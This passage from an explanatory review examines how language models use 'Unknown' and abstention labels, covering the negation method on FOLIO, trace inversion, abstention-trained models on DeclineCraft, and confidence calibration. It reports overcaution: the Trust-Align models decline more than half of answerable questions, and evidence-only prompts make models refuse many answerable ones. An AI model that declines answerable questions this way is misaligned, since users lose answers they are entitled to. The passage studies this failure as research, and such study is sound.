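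4. If both are still Unknown, the model answers two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail the claim, and do they entail its negation? One "yes" and one "no" give a definite label. Any other result leaves the claim Unknown.
5. If both labels are definite but don't fit together, a further prompt asks the model to choose between the two consistent possibilities.

The method was tested on 204 FOLIO problems written as logical formulas, which makes negation unambiguous. The premises neither prove nor disprove 69 of the claims. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

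| Model and method | Accuracy | "Unknown" answers | Correct among them | Open claims called true or false | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single answer | 63.7% | 117 | 61 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, negation method | 68.1% | 110 | 61 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single answer | 42.2% | 154 | 56 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, negation method | 49.0% | 120 | 48 | 21 | 4.9 |

Accuracy rose by 4.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Claude. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "unknown" seven fewer times and recognised as many open claims as before. Claude wrongly answered "unknown" 26 fewer times but labelled eight more open claims true or false.

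Each problem took up to six calls to the model, and more than half took all six. Huang and colleagues did not compare the method with asking the original question the same number of times, so some of the gain might have come from the extra attempts alone. An earlier version with three calls did not improve GPT-5.2's accuracy, which suggests that the way the method combines the answers matters. The models also had to answer without written reasoning, so the scores don't measure their full ability. The researchers caution that the results do not establish that the method works outside this formal test.

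The negation method's biggest weakness is that it can't catch an error the model makes on both the claim and its negation. GPT-5.2 still answered "Unknown" to 49 of the 135 settled claims, and Claude to 72. The method returns "Unknown" only when the model has given that label to both the claim and its negation, so all of these wrong answers had passed the consistency test. If a model can't find a proof of the claim, asking about the negation gives it another attempt but no new information.

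Definite verdicts can be consistent with each other and wrong too. A model that applies the closed-world assumption to the ferry premises will label "Carla is aboard" false and "Carla is not aboard" true. These labels don't contradict each other, so the method would accept them after two calls.

### Reconstructing the question a model answered

A consistent answer may still be an answer to a different question. If a model is asked how many slices of pizza are left and assumes that there were 12 to begin with, it has answered a question about a 12-slice pizza. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, propose a method called trace inversion, which looks for such substitutions in three steps:

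1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that it seems to answer.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the original. If at least two find a mismatch, the system abstains.

One check converts both questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Another prompts the model to assess whether the two questions have the same framing, intent and context. The last uses a separate model, Granite Guardian, to judge whether the original question supports the reconstructed one.

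An example from the bias test BBQ describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, then asks who was not comfortable using the phone, which cannot be determined from the text. The method reconstructed a question from one model's reasoning about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable. That change encourages the model to guess from a stereotype. Granite Guardian detected the change, although the similarity score did not.

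Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when the model's answer was right, or abstained when that answer was wrong or the question had no answer. Trace inversion got about 73% of these decisions right on average and outperformed five other methods in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. Its average gain over the best competing method was 8.7%. The similarity score worked best, at 84%, on mathematics and knowledge questions, where an invented detail noticeably changes the question. It did much worse on subtler changes of intent.

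If the model understands the question but makes a mistake in its reasoning, the method may still reconstruct the right question and miss the mistake, as happened when GPT-5.4-nano overlooked part of the proof about Kendra. The method also depends on the model writing down the assumption that changed the question. The score rewards abstaining on any question the model would get wrong, so it doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or the model failed to use it.

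### Models trained to abstain

Training can make models abstain much more often without making them much better at choosing when to abstain. Thakur and colleagues used DeclineCraft, whose unanswerable questions concern *Minecraft* items missing from the search results, to test three models trained to abstain. The table compares these models with the ones they were built from. The two Trust-Align models learned to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1 learned to reply "I don't know" and explain what was missing.

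| Trained model | Correct abstention, before → after | Answerable questions attempted, after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 36% → 89% | 44% | 49% → 23% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57% → 90% | 43% | 58% → 25% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 36% → 88% | 73% | 49% → 45% |

The Trust-Align models declined more than half of the answerable questions. The 395 that Trust-Align 3B declined were only slightly harder than average for its parent model, which had scored 43% on them and 49% overall. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as its parent.

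Abstain-R1 lost less, but much of its improvement came from its prompt. With the same prompt, its parent model abstained correctly on 76% of unanswerable questions and attempted 76% of answerable ones. Training raised correct abstentions to 88% but lowered attempts to 73%. That is real progress for a small model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly just as often and attempted 79% of answerable questions without such training.

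Thakur and colleagues conclude that the three models moved along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering without improving it. Trust-Align was at a disadvantage because its training discouraged answering from memory, which this test allows. A prompt can have the same effect. When Thakur and colleagues told other models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of these refusals to answer answerable questions followed the instruction correctly, because the passage was the right one for fewer than half of those questions.

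### Which remedies improve judgement

Some remedies only move the threshold for answering "Unknown", while others help the model tell open claims from settled ones. Platt scaling, a standard way to correct confidence scores, is the first kind. It can turn a reported 90% into a more accurate 60%, but it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) compares it with SuffiCE, a method that trains a model on the same problem with different pieces of evidence. SuffiCE samples ten answers for each version of the problem and trains the model's confidence to match the share that are correct.

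In one medical case, a newborn had Hirschsprung disease, which only a biopsy could confirm. Given only the patient's history and an X-ray, the model was right 40% of the time, but before training its confidence was 99%. After training, its confidence was 51%, and it rose to 97% only when the biopsy result was added. On emergency cases, Platt scaling reduced the average squared error of Kimi K2.6's confidence scores from 0.219 to 0.124. It did not improve how well the model ranked correct answers above wrong ones, which stayed at 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SuffiCE raised this ranking score to 0.84.

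The table sorts the remedies by their main effect.

| Remedy | Result | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offering "I abstain" (Moon) | Abstention on answerable questions rose from 20% to 91% | Threshold |
| Platt scaling | More accurate confidence, same ranking | Threshold |
| Trust-Align | Far more correct abstentions, but over half of answerable questions declined | Mostly threshold |
| Negation method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recall fell from 81% to 70%, false unknowns from 73% to 53% of settled claims | Mostly threshold |
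| Negation method, GPT-5.2 | Same recall, false unknowns fell from 41% to 36% of settled claims | Ability, slightly |
| Trace inversion | More correct decisions than five other methods | Probably ability |
| SuffiCE | Better ranking of right and wrong answers | Ability |
| Searching for evidence in DeclineCraft | Correct abstention rose from 17% to 56%, attempts at answerable questions from 91% to 97% | Ability |

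Trace inversion may reflect better ability, because the researchers had already tuned the confidence thresholds of two rival methods on separate questions. A better threshold alone would probably not have let those methods match it. A prompt can also do more than move the threshold if it reminds a model to make a check it would otherwise skip, as the system prompt tested on AbstentionBench may have done.

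SuffiCE counts evidence as sufficient if the model is likely to answer correctly, even when it relies on memory or an educated guess. Predicting the model's success more accurately therefore doesn't establish whether the evidence supports the answer. A user who asks "Does this file prove it?" needs a separate judgement of the evidence.

### What a user can infer from each label

Under the single-answer prompt on FOLIO, GPT-5.2's definite verdicts were right 79% of the time and its "Unknown" verdicts 52% of the time. Claude's "Unknown" verdicts were right 36% of the time, but 34% of all the claims were open, so an "Unknown" from Claude gave a user almost no information about whether a claim was open.

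These figures also depend on how common open claims are. GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown" for 88% of open claims and 41% of settled ones. If it kept those rates, its "Unknown" answers would be right 19% of the time in a collection where one claim in ten was open, and 76% of the time where six in ten were.

"True" should mean that the evidence establishes the claim, and a user can ask which passage does so. "False" needs more care because its definition varies. The prompt in *LLMpedia* requires a contradiction, but *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also allows "refute" when a thorough search finds nothing to support the claim. Under that definition, a treatment that nobody has studied may be labeled "refuted".

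"Unknown" is most useful when the model must name the missing fact, as in the second step of the negation method. If it replies that the file doesn't give the date of the booster, a nurse can look for the date. If the nurse finds it in the file, the "unknown" was wrong. If the model can't name a missing fact, the user has less reason to believe that the evidence is incomplete.

A user asking about Carla can make an "Unknown" answer informative by defining all three labels and explaining that the passenger list may not include everyone aboard. The user can reserve "Unknown" for claims that the premises neither prove nor disprove, and offer "I can't tell" for cases the model can't work out. The user can also ask for the premises that support the verdict, or the missing fact, and for the model's confidence as a separate number. The user can then ask about the negation in a new conversation,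 so that the first answer doesn't influence the second.

A model can misuse the "cannot be determined" label even when the question is well worded. Someone who plans to check thousands of files can measure how often this happens by first trying the question on a sample of claims that people have already sorted into settled and open. The sample should include open claims for which the file contains related but insufficient information, since a model is most likely to miss these.
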